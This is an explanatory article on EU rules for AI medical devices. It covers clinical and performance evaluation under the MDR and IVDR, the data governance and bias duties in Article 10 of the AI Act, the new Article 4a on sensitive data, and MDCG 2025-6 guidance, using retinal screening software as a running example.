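# Data governance, clinical evaluation and performance evaluation for AI medical devices in the EU

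## How the EU assesses an AI medical device

An AI medical device is a medical device or an in vitro diagnostic that is, or contains, an artificial intelligence system. The EU regulates medical devices under Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the MDR) and in vitro diagnostics, which test samples taken from the body, under Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (the IVDR). Both require the manufacturer to have clinical evidence that the finished device is safe and works. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds requirements for AI systems in its high-risk category, including the rules in Article 10 on the data that developers use to build and test a system. The MDR and IVDR already apply, but the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because the EU legislature postponed them by a year in July 2026.

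In the EU, the manufacturer assesses its own device against the regulations, puts the CE marking on it to declare that it conforms, and may then sell it throughout the EU. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body must first check the manufacturer's work. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that are officially designated to do this. No EU agency approves devices centrally, as the Food and Drug Administration does in the United States. Manufacturers' submissions to notified bodies are often confidential, according to *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms* (2021), so outsiders seldom see the evidence behind a notified body's certificate.

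### From intended purpose to notified body

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of preventable blindness, and screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to catch it early. AI software can now read these photographs. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* (Grzybowski and Jin, 2026) reviewed 13 of these systems that carried the CE marking and were available in the EU in October 2025.

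The assessment of an AI medical device begins with its intended purpose, meaning the use, patients and setting for which the manufacturer says it is meant. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) explains that regulators look for this purpose on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the member states agree non-binding guidance on the MDR and IVDR. Software that searches medical images for findings to support a diagnosis can qualify as a medical device, but software for invoicing or staff planning does not.

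The software LuxIA screens adults with diabetes for "more-than-mild" diabetic retinopathy, according to Ophthalmology Times' *LuxIA receives CE-MDR certification* (2025). A manufacturer of software with that purpose needs evidence about adults already diagnosed with diabetes. The software has to separate moderate and severe disease from mild disease or none. Each claim to find another eye disease needs its own support. Eyenuk's rival system, EyeArt, was first approved in the EU for diabetic retinopathy and later for age-related macular degeneration and glaucomatous nerve damage, according to Healio's *EyeArt AI system approved in EU for detecting AMD* (2023).

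The intended purpose also determines which of the MDR's four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb or III) a device falls into. Under Rule 11 of Annex VIII, software whose output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

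Manufacturers have placed similar eye-screening tools in different classes. LuxIA and EyeArt are in class IIb. RetCAD, which looks for diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration in the same kind of photograph, is in class IIa, as Med-Tech News' *Eye screening solution receives MDR CE certification* reports. Its maker describes it as assisting eye care providers, whereas Eyenuk calls EyeArt autonomous. Autonomy cannot fully explain the difference in class, because IDx-DR, which clinicians may use without verifying its output, held a class IIa certificate in 2021. Some older tools are in class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists several, including iGradingM, whose CE marking dates from 2012, five years before the EU adopted the MDR. A new product of that kind is unlikely to qualify for class I under Rule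 11.

If the retinal software is in class IIa or above, its manufacturer must go to a notified body, which audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews technical documentation. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body reviews the documentation for a sample of devices. Before issuing a certificate, it examines at least one representative device for each generic group in class IIb and for each broader category in class IIa, according to MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (MDCG 2025-6). A company with several similar class IIa products may therefore hold a certificate that covers a product whose file the notified body has not yet read in detail.

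### Clinical data, clinical evidence and clinical evaluation

The core of that file is the clinical evaluation. Article 2 of the MDR defines it in terms of clinical data, which is information about safety or performance from the use of a device. Such data can come from clinical investigations of the device itself, published studies of an equivalent device, peer-reviewed reports of other clinical experience with either one, or surveillance after the device reaches the market. The results of running the software on retinal photographs in a properly designed study can therefore be clinical data about the software, but the photographs alone are not.

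Clinical evaluation is the planned, continuous process of generating, collecting, analysing and assessing clinical data about a device. Clinical evidence is that data together with the results of the evaluation, "of a sufficient amount and quality" for a qualified person to judge whether the device is safe and brings its intended clinical benefit.

Under Article 61(1) of the MDR, the manufacturer specifies and justifies the level of clinical evidence, which must suit the device's characteristics and intended purpose. The MDR sets no minimum number of patients. Annex XIV requires the manufacturer to write a clinical evaluation plan. This includes a clinical development plan that runs from exploratory work, such as feasibility and pilot studies, to confirmatory studies and post-market follow-up, with milestones and possible acceptance criteria. The manufacturer also gathers and appraises the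 data, looks for gaps, fills them, and writes a clinical evaluation report.

MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (MDCG 2020-1, 2020) provides questions for judging the result. Do the data support the intended use, target groups and clinical claims? How new is the technology, and how much research has been done on it? Was the dataset appropriate and up to date, and were the study design and statistics sound?

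The MDR defines clinical benefit as a positive impact on someone's health, on patient management or on public health, and outcomes related to diagnosis count. In its guidance, MDCG accepts that the benefit of diagnostic software may lie in accurate medical information, since the patient's outcome depends on later tests and treatments. The maker of the retinal software would have to prove that it finds the disease, but would not ordinarily have to prove that fewer people go blind.

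### The three elements of the evidence for software

MDCG 2020-1 divides the evidence for medical software into valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. Manufacturers do not have to address these in order, and clinical performance results can help establish the clinical association.

A valid clinical association is a well-founded or clinically accepted link between the software's output and a condition or physiological state. The retinal software's output is a finding of more-than-mild retinopathy, which rests on visible signs such as small haemorrhages. Ophthalmologists have long graded the disease from such signs, so literature and professional guidelines should be enough to show the association. The link is sometimes less certain, as in one of MDCG's worked examples, an app that measures sleep quality with a phone's motion sensor and microphone and also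 estimates whether a patient with sleep apnoea will benefit from a breathing device. Research supports the connection between sleep quality and general well-being but does not firmly support the prediction about treatment, so the manufacturer has to generate the missing data for that prediction.

Technical performance is the software's ability to turn input data into the intended output accurately, reliably and precisely. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary software verification, but manufacturers can also use curated databases or previously collected patient data. The developer of the retinal software might check that two photographs of the same eye yield the same result and that the software rejects blurred images. MDCG's list of relevant characteristics includes accuracy, cybersecurity and "generalisability". Generalisability is the ability to extend performance from the test dataset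 to the broader intended population, so good results on photographs from one clinic do not establish it.

Clinical performance is a device's ability to produce clinically relevant output in line with its intended purpose. MDCG expects tests to cover the intended uses, target populations, operating conditions and all intended user groups. For the retinal software, the obvious measures are sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears).

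The target population matters even when those two figures stay the same. Suppose both are 90% and 100 of 1,000 people have the disease. The software correctly flags 90 of them, but it also flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, so only half of its positive results are right. If 300 of the 1,000 have the disease, it flags 270 correctly and 70 wrongly, and this share, called the positive predictive value, rises to 79%. A study in a specialist eye clinic, where disease is common, would therefore overstate how far staff in a general screening programme can trust a positive result.

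Evaluation continues after launch. The MDCG expects manufacturers to monitor real-world performance and to consider revalidating clinical performance at each new release. If they don't revalidate, it expects them to record why in the technical documentation.

### Performance evaluation under the IVDR

Software that analyses pathology slides does a similar job but falls under a different law, the IVDR. A pathologist stains and scans a thin slice of biopsy tissue, and the software marks areas that look like cancer. The IVDR applies because the software's purpose is to examine specimens removed from the body, whereas a retinal photograph is an image of the body itself. The IVDR has classes A to D instead of I to III.

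Article 56 and Annex XIII of the IVDR require a performance evaluation, with a plan at the start and a report at the end. Its elements correspond closely to those for the retinal software, and MDCG 2020-1 treats them in pairs:

- **Scientific validity** is the counterpart of the valid clinical association. The manufacturer shows that the tissue patterns the software reports really do indicate cancer.
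- **Analytical performance** is the counterpart of technical performance. Here the manufacturer might test whether the software still finds small areas of tumour when laboratories use different stains or scanners.
- **Clinical performance** has the same name in both regulations, but the IVDR defines it as the ability to yield results that correlate with a clinical condition, given the target population and the intended user.

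The last definition is narrower than the MDR's, which extends to clinical benefit for patients. The IVDR is stricter about studies, though. It requires a clinical performance study for devices of every class, unless the manufacturer can justify relying on other sources of clinical performance data. The MDR has a comparable presumption only for implants and class III devices, which need clinical investigation data unless an exception applies, so the maker of class IIa or IIb retinal software has more freedom to choose its evidence.

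### Existing patient records or a new study

Both manufacturers would prefer to use cases that hospitals already have on file. Eye clinics keep photographs with expert grades, and pathology departments keep slides with known diagnoses, so a developer can run new software on old cases within weeks. This kind of study is called retrospective. In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients and collect the data as they go, which takes longer and costs more.

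According to MDCG 2020-1, retrospective analysis may be more appropriate where the research does not affect patient management and poses no risk to patients. To use it, the manufacturer must have adequate access to datasets of sufficient quantity and quality from the target population. Data from outside the EU can be used if the manufacturer justifies their applicability. A prospective study "may be required" where the software predicts a patient's future state, or where its output affects clinical outcomes or patient management decisions.

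The word "may" matters here because MDCG's own examples do not follow a strict rule. The sleep app predicts whether a treatment will succeed, yet MDCG suggests testing the prediction with a retrospective study of existing data. For software that outlines organs in CT scans, MDCG considers a usability assessment enough, together with the established association and the technical results, and adds that a manufacturer can analyse existing scans where it has them. If those scans do not represent the variability of the input, a prospective clinical investigation could supply the missing data.

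The retinal software falls between these cases. It detects a disease that is already present, and an archive of graded photographs can test this ability well. But in an autonomous screening programme, a negative result is also a decision about patient management, because it may mean that no ophthalmologist looks at the patient's eyes until the next appointment. An archive also reveals little about how a nurse with a new camera will use the product or how many photographs will be unreadable. The argument for relying on existing records is much stronger for software that only offers a specialist a second opinion. MDCG leaves the choice to the manufacturer, who has to defend it to the notified body.

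### When the AI Act treats the device as high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR and IVDR, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, which a notified body carries out for medical devices.

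The second condition ties the AI Act to the device classes. MDCG 2025-6 works out the result in its answer to Question 2, on the assumption that the AI system meets the first condition:

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| MDR | Classes IIa, IIb and III; class I devices that are sterile, measure something or are reusable surgical instruments; most Annex XVI products (those without a medical purpose) | Other class I devices |
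| IVDR | Classes B, C and D; sterile class A devices | Non-sterile class A devices |
| Either | | Devices that a health institution makes and uses in-house under Article 5(5) |

The retinal software is a medical device in its own right and is in class IIa or IIb, so it meets both conditions. The pathology software also meets them if it is in class B or above. If a hospital wrote the same retinal software for its own patients and complied with Article 5(5) of the MDR, no notified body would be involved and the software would not be high-risk, though MDCG has announced further guidance on such in-house devices.

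The device's class under the MDR or IVDR determines whether the AI system is high-risk, but high-risk status does not raise the device's class, so class IIa software remains in class IIa.

Amendments of July 2026 narrowed the first condition for AI that is only part of a larger device. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under Article 6(1b), it still counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI routine that arranges the menus of a retinal camera would probably fall outside the high-risk category, even if the camera itself needs a notified body. The amendment does not change the classification of the retinal software, because that software is itself the device.

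The notified body will check whether a high-risk device meets the AI Act's requirements, including Article 10, as part of the assessment it already carries out under the MDR or IVDR, rather than in a separate procedure.

### The dates of application

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Under Article 113 of the amended Act, the high-risk rules apply to AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The legislature said it delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the retinal software must satisfy the MDR in full, while its manufacturer has until August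 2028 to prepare for Article 10.

Notified bodies that already work under the MDR or IVDR may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so a body that wants to continue will presumably need a designation under the AI Act.

Article 111(2) contains a lasting exemption for high-risk systems placed on the market before 2 August 2028. The Act's high-risk duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Under Recital 39 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, this test applies to the type and model, so once one unit has lawfully reached the market, the manufacturer may keep selling units of the same design without new certification. On this point the recital supersedes MDCG 2025-6 (June 2025), which used the old date of 2 August 2027 and counted each unit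 separately, so that every copy sold after that date would have had to comply.

The exemption may not last long for software, because manufacturers update it often. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Correcting a typing error in the retinal software's menu would not qualify. Retraining the model on new photographs might qualify, and adding a claim that the software detects glaucoma would.

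Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the system's design has changed. This deadline could matter for retinal screening, which public health services often run. However, the Act does not define "public authority", and whether a public hospital counts as one is open to argument.

The list of duties may become shorter before any of these dates. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where the MDR, the IVDR or another product law may apply in place of Articles 9 to 15, among others, because it already provides equivalent protection. A separate proposal to reform the device regulations could further change how they interact with the AI Act.

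## What Article 10 of the AI Act requires of training, validation and testing data

Article 10 is one of the provisions that the Commission may limit for medical devices by August 2027, but it has not yet done so. Recital 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists bias first among the AI-specific risks that the high-risk requirements address in addition to the product laws.

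The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. It differs from the 2024 original mainly in moving the rule on sensitive personal data to a new Article 4a. The Act calls the responsible company the "provider", which for the retinal software is its manufacturer.

### Training, validation and testing data

Article 3 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines three kinds of data by their use. Developers use training data to fit the system's "learnable parameters", the numbers inside the model that change automatically as it processes graded photographs. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune the settings it does not learn, such as how long training runs. This helps them catch overfitting, in which a model memorises its training photographs and does badly on new ones, and underfitting, in which it has learned too little.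 They use testing data for an independent evaluation, to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market or into service.

The validation set may be part of the training set, with a fixed or changing split. The Act has no similar allowance for testing data. If the retinal software's developers look at the test results, adjust the model and test again on the same photographs, they are in effect using those photographs for validation. The need for independent testing data also affects how they divide the archive. A patient's two eyes tend to look alike, so putting one in the training set and the other in the testing set would make the software seem better than it is.

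Article 9(8) also requires manufacturers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand. For example, a manufacturer might require the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 85%. Manufacturers can choose the figure, provided that it suits the intended purpose.

The Act's use of "validation" can mislead people who work with medical devices. For them, validating a device means showing that the finished product works for its intended users and patients. Clinical researchers also call it "external validation" when they test a finished model on patients from another hospital, but under the Act the photographs from such a trial would be testing data. If a company writes only that it "validated the software on 15,000 photographs" in its technical file, readers can't tell whether it used the photographs to tune the software or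 to show that the finished product performs as intended.

### The eight matters in Article 10(2)

Article 10(2) requires data governance practices for training, validation and testing data that suit the system's intended purpose. It lists eight matters that these practices must cover "in particular", so the list is not exhaustive. Because Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, the manufacturer needs a written record of each.

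| Point | Matter | What the maker of the retinal software might record |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Why the software reads one photograph per eye, and why it groups moderate with severe disease |
| (b) | Collection and origin of the data; original purpose, if personal | Which clinics took the photographs, when and with which cameras; that they took them for routine care |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Who graded the photographs, on what scale and how they settled disagreements; which photographs the team removed |
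| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | That a grade based on a photograph agrees with what an ophthalmologist would find in the eye |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | How many photographs of severe disease the team needs, and how many the clinics hold |
| (f) | Examination for possible biases | Missed disease and false alarms by age, sex, ethnicity, clinic and camera |
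| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | A second round of grading or newly collected photographs, with results before and after |
| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | That the archive has almost no patients over 80, and the plan for finding some |

The preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*) says that openness about the original purpose of the data should make it easier to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For example, a manufacturer may want to develop a product using photographs that a clinic took to treat its patients. Recording the original purpose does not make this reuse lawful, but it shows the manufacturer where it needs a legal basis.

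Cleaning can also harm a dataset. Blurred photographs are hard to grade, so a developer will want to delete them. But cataracts blur photographs and are common in older people, so a strict quality rule may remove many of the oldest patients. The remaining photographs would be clearer but less like those from a real screening programme. A careful record would give the rule and the ages of the patients it excluded.

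The assumptions in point (d) are easy to overlook because they often seem obvious to developers. For example, diabetes can make the centre of the retina swell, but a flat photograph shows this only indirectly. If the graders saw only photographs, the labels record visible signs of swelling, and the manufacturer has to justify treating the labels as a diagnosis.

Better access to data could help with points (e) and (h). According to Recital 68, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the European health data space, an EU scheme for sharing health data, should give developers and notified bodies non-discriminatory access. If the manufacturer still cannot find enough patients over 80, it can narrow the intended purpose to exclude them. That would formally remove the data gap, but the device would no longer be intended for some of the people most likely to have eye disease.

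### The quality standard in Article 10(3)

Under Article 10(3), datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and without errors "to the best extent possible". The list of requirements ends with the words "in view of the intended purpose". The Commission's original 2021 proposal had none of these qualifiers. It required data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, a standard that no real archive of patient records could meet.

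The requirement that data be "relevant" is still unqualified. Even excellent photographs of eyes injured in accidents have no evident use in software that detects diabetic eye damage.

Article 10 requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" but sets no numerical threshold. A dataset need not match the patient population exactly, and how closely it must match is the most disputed question about Article 10.

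The phrase "to the best extent possible" qualifies both freedom from errors and completeness. Recital 67 counts labels as part of the dataset, so a wrong grade is an error in the data even if the photograph is perfect. Experienced graders disagree about borderline eyes, and some mistakes will remain whatever procedure is used. The manufacturer therefore has to show serious effort, for example by having two people grade each photograph and a third settle disagreements. The Act does not specify how far cost may limit that effort. The recital adds that the duty should not prevent the use of privacy-preserving techniques, so a manufacturer may remove details that could identify patients even though this makes the records less complete.

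The Commission's summary of Article 10 describes the datasets as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". It omits the Article's qualifiers, which are "sufficiently" before "representative" and "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors". The summary has no legal force, and a manufacturer that relied on it would set itself an impossible standard.

The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" comes at the end of the list and could grammatically apply only to "complete". It makes more sense applied to the whole list, because whether data are relevant or representative depends on what they are for. Software for adults with diabetes does not need photographs of children. But if the manufacturer advertises that the software works with any retinal camera, photographs from a single camera model are unlikely to be enough.

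Article 10(3) also requires datasets to have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. The appropriate properties can differ between datasets. For example, severe retinopathy is rare in screening, so developers may include more severe cases in the training set to give the model enough examples. The same proportion of severe cases in a testing set would inflate the share of positive results that are correct, unless the manufacturer adjusts for it.

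Finally, a combination of datasets can meet the standard where no single one does. For example, a dataset of mostly younger patients from one clinic can be combined with a dataset of mostly older patients from another. In practice, though, a wide range of patients in the training set cannot make up for a narrow range in the testing set. If the testing set contains nobody over 80, its results are not evidence that the software works for people of that age.

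### The setting of use, and systems without training

Article 10(4) requires datasets to take into account, as far as the intended purpose requires, what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. The Act does not define these four adjectives. For the retinal software, geography plausibly covers the regions where it will be sold, and context covers whether the camera is in a hospital or a pharmacy. Behaviour could include whether nurses use drops to widen the pupils before taking a photograph. Function could mean whether the software decides who sees a specialist or gives that specialist a second opinion.

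Under Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data reflecting the specific setting in which it is meant to be used "shall be presumed to comply" with the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) (European Commission, *Article 42*). For example, a manufacturer that trained and tested its software on photographs from French screening clinics benefits from the presumption if it sells the software for use in such clinics. If it then sells the same software to pharmacies in Poland, it has to show by other means that its data take the new setting into account.

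The condition for the presumption is nearly the same as the requirement itself, so the presumption is less helpful than it looks. It presumably helps most in a dispute, when an authority would have to explain why data from the right setting were still inadequate. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, it applies without prejudice to harmonised standards, so a manufacturer can use both. It does not cover Article 10(3) or the bias examination. For example, the French photographs could reflect their setting very well and still contain many wrong grades.

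For AI systems built without training a model, Article 10(6) applies these requirements only to the testing data. An expert system that reasons from rules supplied by ophthalmologists, for example, has no training set, but the manufacturer still needs sound data to test it. The Commission's summary suggests that the requirements cover "all datasets" even where there is no training, but here too the article is narrower.

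### What the bias examination looks for

The Act does not define bias. Article 10(2)(f) requires examination of the data only for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. If the software often misses retinopathy in people with cataracts, the bias affects their health, and the manufacturer has to deal with it whether or not discrimination law protects them as a group. A slight excess of left eyes in the archive would probably not count, since it is unlikely to harm anyone.

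Bias in data is usually divided into selection, measurement and label bias. Article 10 does not name these types, but the distinction is useful because each needs a different remedy.

Selection bias concerns who is in the dataset. If all the photographs come from hospital eye clinics, most of the patients had a referral, and people who cannot easily travel to a hospital are missing. The remedy is to collect photographs from the people left out.

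Measurement bias concerns how the data record those people. Suppose clinics in poorer districts have older cameras, whose dim photographs hide small haemorrhages. Even if every patient is in the dataset with the correct diagnosis, the software will miss more disease in those districts. The manufacturer could adapt the software to the older cameras or exclude those cameras from its intended purpose.

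Label bias is systematic error in the labels from which the software learns. For example, graders might miss haemorrhages more often in darkly pigmented retinas and mark diseased eyes as healthy. More photographs labelled by the same graders would repeat the mistake, so the manufacturer would need better grading. Label bias is also the hardest of the three kinds of bias to notice, because software that copies the graders' errors will score well if the same people graded the testing data.

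Article 10(2)(f) singles out cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which Recital 67 calls feedback loops. Suppose two groups of patients each have 100 cases of retinopathy, and the software flags 90 cases in one group and 75 in the other. Only flagged patients see an ophthalmologist, and the clinic records everyone else as healthy. Its records then contain 10 false "healthy" labels for one group and 25 for the other. If the manufacturer retrains the software on those records, it learns to treat the missed signs as normal, especially in the group it already served worse. According to the recital, such biases may "gradually increase" and amplify existing discrimination. The clinic could break the loop by sending a random sample of patients with negative results to an ophthalmologist.

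### Why the search for bias may need sensitive data

Overall sensitivity can hide a serious difference between groups. Suppose the testing set contains 1,000 people with retinopathy, of whom 900 belong to an ethnic majority and 100 to a minority. The software finds 828 cases in the majority and 72 in the minority. Its sensitivity is 90% overall, but 92% for the majority and 72% for the minority. The manufacturer could not detect this difference without a record of ethnicity.

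Health data can be necessary for the same reason, for instance to compare patients with and without cataracts. Ethnic origin and health are both special categories of personal data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so the manufacturer can compare men with women under the ordinary rules for personal data. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, treats the problem as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

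Sensitive data may reveal a bias without being enough to correct it. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out that an organisation allowed to use data on ethnicity still cannot always develop a non-discriminatory system. In the example, 100 patients are enough to show the difference but probably too few to retrain the model.

### Article 4a and the GDPR

Article 4a(1) allows the provider of a high-risk system to process special categories of data "exceptionally", to the extent "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias under Article 10(2). It replaced Article 10(5), which the July 2026 amendments deleted. The manufacturer must meet all of these conditions:

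- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The manufacturer limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or give them access.
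- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its processing records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have achieved the aim.

The condition about other data could decide many cases. For example, pigmentation at the back of the eye varies with ethnic origin, and software can estimate the pigmentation from a retinal photograph. If that estimate shows the same gap in performance as ethnicity data would, the manufacturer will struggle to justify collecting that data as well.

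Article 4a's ban on access by other parties may conflict with outside checks of the data. Annex VII of the Act gives notified bodies full access to the datasets where they need it for their work, and Recital 67 allows manufacturers to hire outside firms to verify their data. Article 4a makes no express exception for either. Deletion may also force a manufacturer that retrains the software a year later to collect the data again. Manufacturers would be wise to keep the results for each group in a form that identifies nobody.

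Article 4a applies alongside the GDPR. The GDPR permits the processing of special categories of personal data for reasons of substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 70* places bias correction under that exception. Article 4a provides that law, but its conditions apply "in addition to" the GDPR's own rules. Because Article 4a covers only work on bias, a manufacturer needs another ground, such as patients' explicit consent, to train software on retinal photographs linked to a diagnosis of diabetes, which are health data.

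In its 2025 proposal for the amendments, the Commission dropped the word "strictly" from the necessity test and extended the permission to other companies and users. The Council of the EU summarised the aim as "facilitating compliance with the data protection laws". According to the National Law Review, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary. The legislature restored the word but kept the wider scope. Article 4a(2) now covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI, on the same conditions. A hospital could rely on it to check whether the retinal software misses more disease in some of its patients than in others, although Article 4a(2) does not require this check.

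The European Disability Forum, which represents people with disabilities, objected that the amendments made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users (EDF, 2026). It argued that this was especially dangerous for groups who already face discrimination. The objection to the wider scope is reasonable, since many more organisations may now handle such data without any duty to find bias. It is weaker for makers of high-risk devices, because their conditions are almost word for word the same as in the old Article 10(5).

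Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, but Article 10 will not bind these manufacturers until August 2028. According to Recital 9, providers should be able to look for bias lawfully while they prepare. The maker of the retinal software can therefore already compare its results by ethnicity, if it meets the conditions, two years before it has to carry out the examination.

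## How Article 10 and clinical evidence fit together under MDCG 2025-6

A manufacturer collecting evidence for the MDR while preparing for Article 10 will want to avoid duplicating work. The main official guidance on this is MDCG 2025-6, which the European Commission published on its website on 19 June 2025. The MDCG endorsed it jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their work on the AI Act. The guidance is not legally binding and does not represent the Commission's official position.

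The introduction to MDCG 2025-6 says the two groups will keep updating the answers, but the Commission's page has only the June 2025 version. Parts of that version are out of date. For example, it still cites Article 10(5), now Article 4a, for the use of sensitive data.

### What the guidance assigns to each law

According to MDCG 2025-6, the MDR and IVDR deal with the risks of medical software but "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". The AI Act is meant to cover those risks.

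Questions 8 to 11 cover data. Under the device regulations, the data used to evaluate the device must be robust, reliable and representative of the intended use, and come from well-designed studies. Article 10 also covers the photographs used to train the retinal software.

MDCG expects manufacturers to keep looking after launch for biases they missed earlier, using the event logs that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record automatically. If the logs show that the retinal software rejects far more photographs from one clinic than from the others, the manufacturer should find out why.

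Question 11 links the two laws most closely. It lists characteristics of the intended patients that data collection should cover: age, gender, sex, race, ethnicity, geographical location and medical condition. Data collection should also cover the environment of use and the "measurement inputs", which for the retinal software would include the type of camera. Training, validation, testing and monitoring datasets should all be large enough and sufficiently represent these characteristics. MDCG calls this fundamental for clinical and performance evaluations too, so a manufacturer can reasonably use one list of patient characteristics for both laws.

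Questions 23 to 26 cover evaluation. MDCG acknowledges that the AI Act does not use the terms "clinical evaluation" or "performance evaluation". The Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the device regulations cover proof of clinical relevance and benefit. MDCG also expects validation under the Act to cover human oversight and transparency. This validation should verify that the device does not infringe fundamental rights, but MDCG does not explain how a manufacturer would test for that.

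According to Question 25, a clinical investigation or performance study of a high-risk device counts as "real-world testing" under the AI Act. It therefore falls outside the exemption in Article 2(8), which covers other research and testing before a product reaches the market. Article 60 sets detailed rules for real-world testing, but they apply to a different group of high-risk systems, listed in Annex III, and do not change the law on device studies. On MDCG's reading, a manufacturer may test the retinal software in clinics before launch if it follows the MDR's rules for clinical investigations.

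Article 11(2) of the AI Act provides for a single set of technical documentation, so the manufacturer's description of the training photographs and its clinical evaluation report belong in the same file.

### Where the guidance departs from the law

MDCG 2025-6 describes the standard for data in several ways, and some are stricter than Article 10.

| | Article 10 | Question 11 | Question 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
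| Representativeness | "Sufficiently representative" | Training data "must be representative of the intended patient population"; later, "sufficiently representative" | "Representative of the intended purpose" |
| Errors | Free of errors "to the best extent possible" | The same | Free of errors "to the extent possible" |
| Bias | Examine the data for certain biases, then take appropriate measures | Examine the data for the same biases | Free of bias "to the extent possible" |

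The strict sentence in Question 11 may be about the device regulations rather than Article 10. Its footnote cites Annex II of the MDR and IVDR, which sets out the contents of the technical documentation. Annex II does not mention training data, but MDCG seems to be reading a duty about it into the regulations. The strict sentence omits the word "sufficiently", which MDCG includes when it summarises the AI Act later in the same answer.

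The reference to freedom from bias in Question 15 has no such explanation. Article 10 requires manufacturers to look for harmful biases and address them, but not to guarantee that none remain. Taken literally, the phrase in Question 15 would count against developers who deliberately add extra cases of severe retinopathy to the training set. A manufacturer whose notified body relies on either sentence can point out that the guidance, unlike the Regulation, is not binding.

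MDCG 2025-6, the joint guidance on Article 10 and devices, presented its answers on data as provisional. It noted that the Commission would first issue general guidelines on high-risk systems and that the European standards bodies were working on a standard for data and bias. The specific application of the Act's data rules to medical devices "will be developed following the adoption of horizontal guidelines".

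### Whether one test can serve both laws

Suppose the maker of the retinal software photographs 2,000 adults with diabetes at ten screening clinics and has an ophthalmologist examine each of them. It keeps the results from its developers until they have finished the software, then runs the final version once on the photographs. It wants to use the outcome both as the AI Act's final test and as the MDR's evidence of clinical performance.

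The case for allowing this is strong. The software, its intended purpose and its patients are the same under both laws. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets manufacturers integrate the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into their existing MDR or IVDR procedures, and MDCG "strongly" encourages them to do so. A second study of the same software in the same kind of patient would cost money and delay the product while adding little new information.

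Article 8(2) allows a manufacturer to combine procedures and paperwork, but the device must still comply fully with each law. A notified body can accept one study report for both purposes only if the report contains what each law requires.

The intended purpose can also differ. The AI Act defines the term much as the MDR does, but applies it to the AI system, while the MDR applies it to the device. For the retinal software, the system and the device are the same thing. In an insulin pump, the AI system may be a component meant to predict blood sugar, while the whole pump is meant to keep the patient's blood sugar in a safe range. Accurate predictions on stored records would not prove that the pump does this.

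The study covers only the testing data, even if its patients match the intended population perfectly. Article 10 also applies to the training and validation data, which the manufacturer has to document separately.

#### Independence

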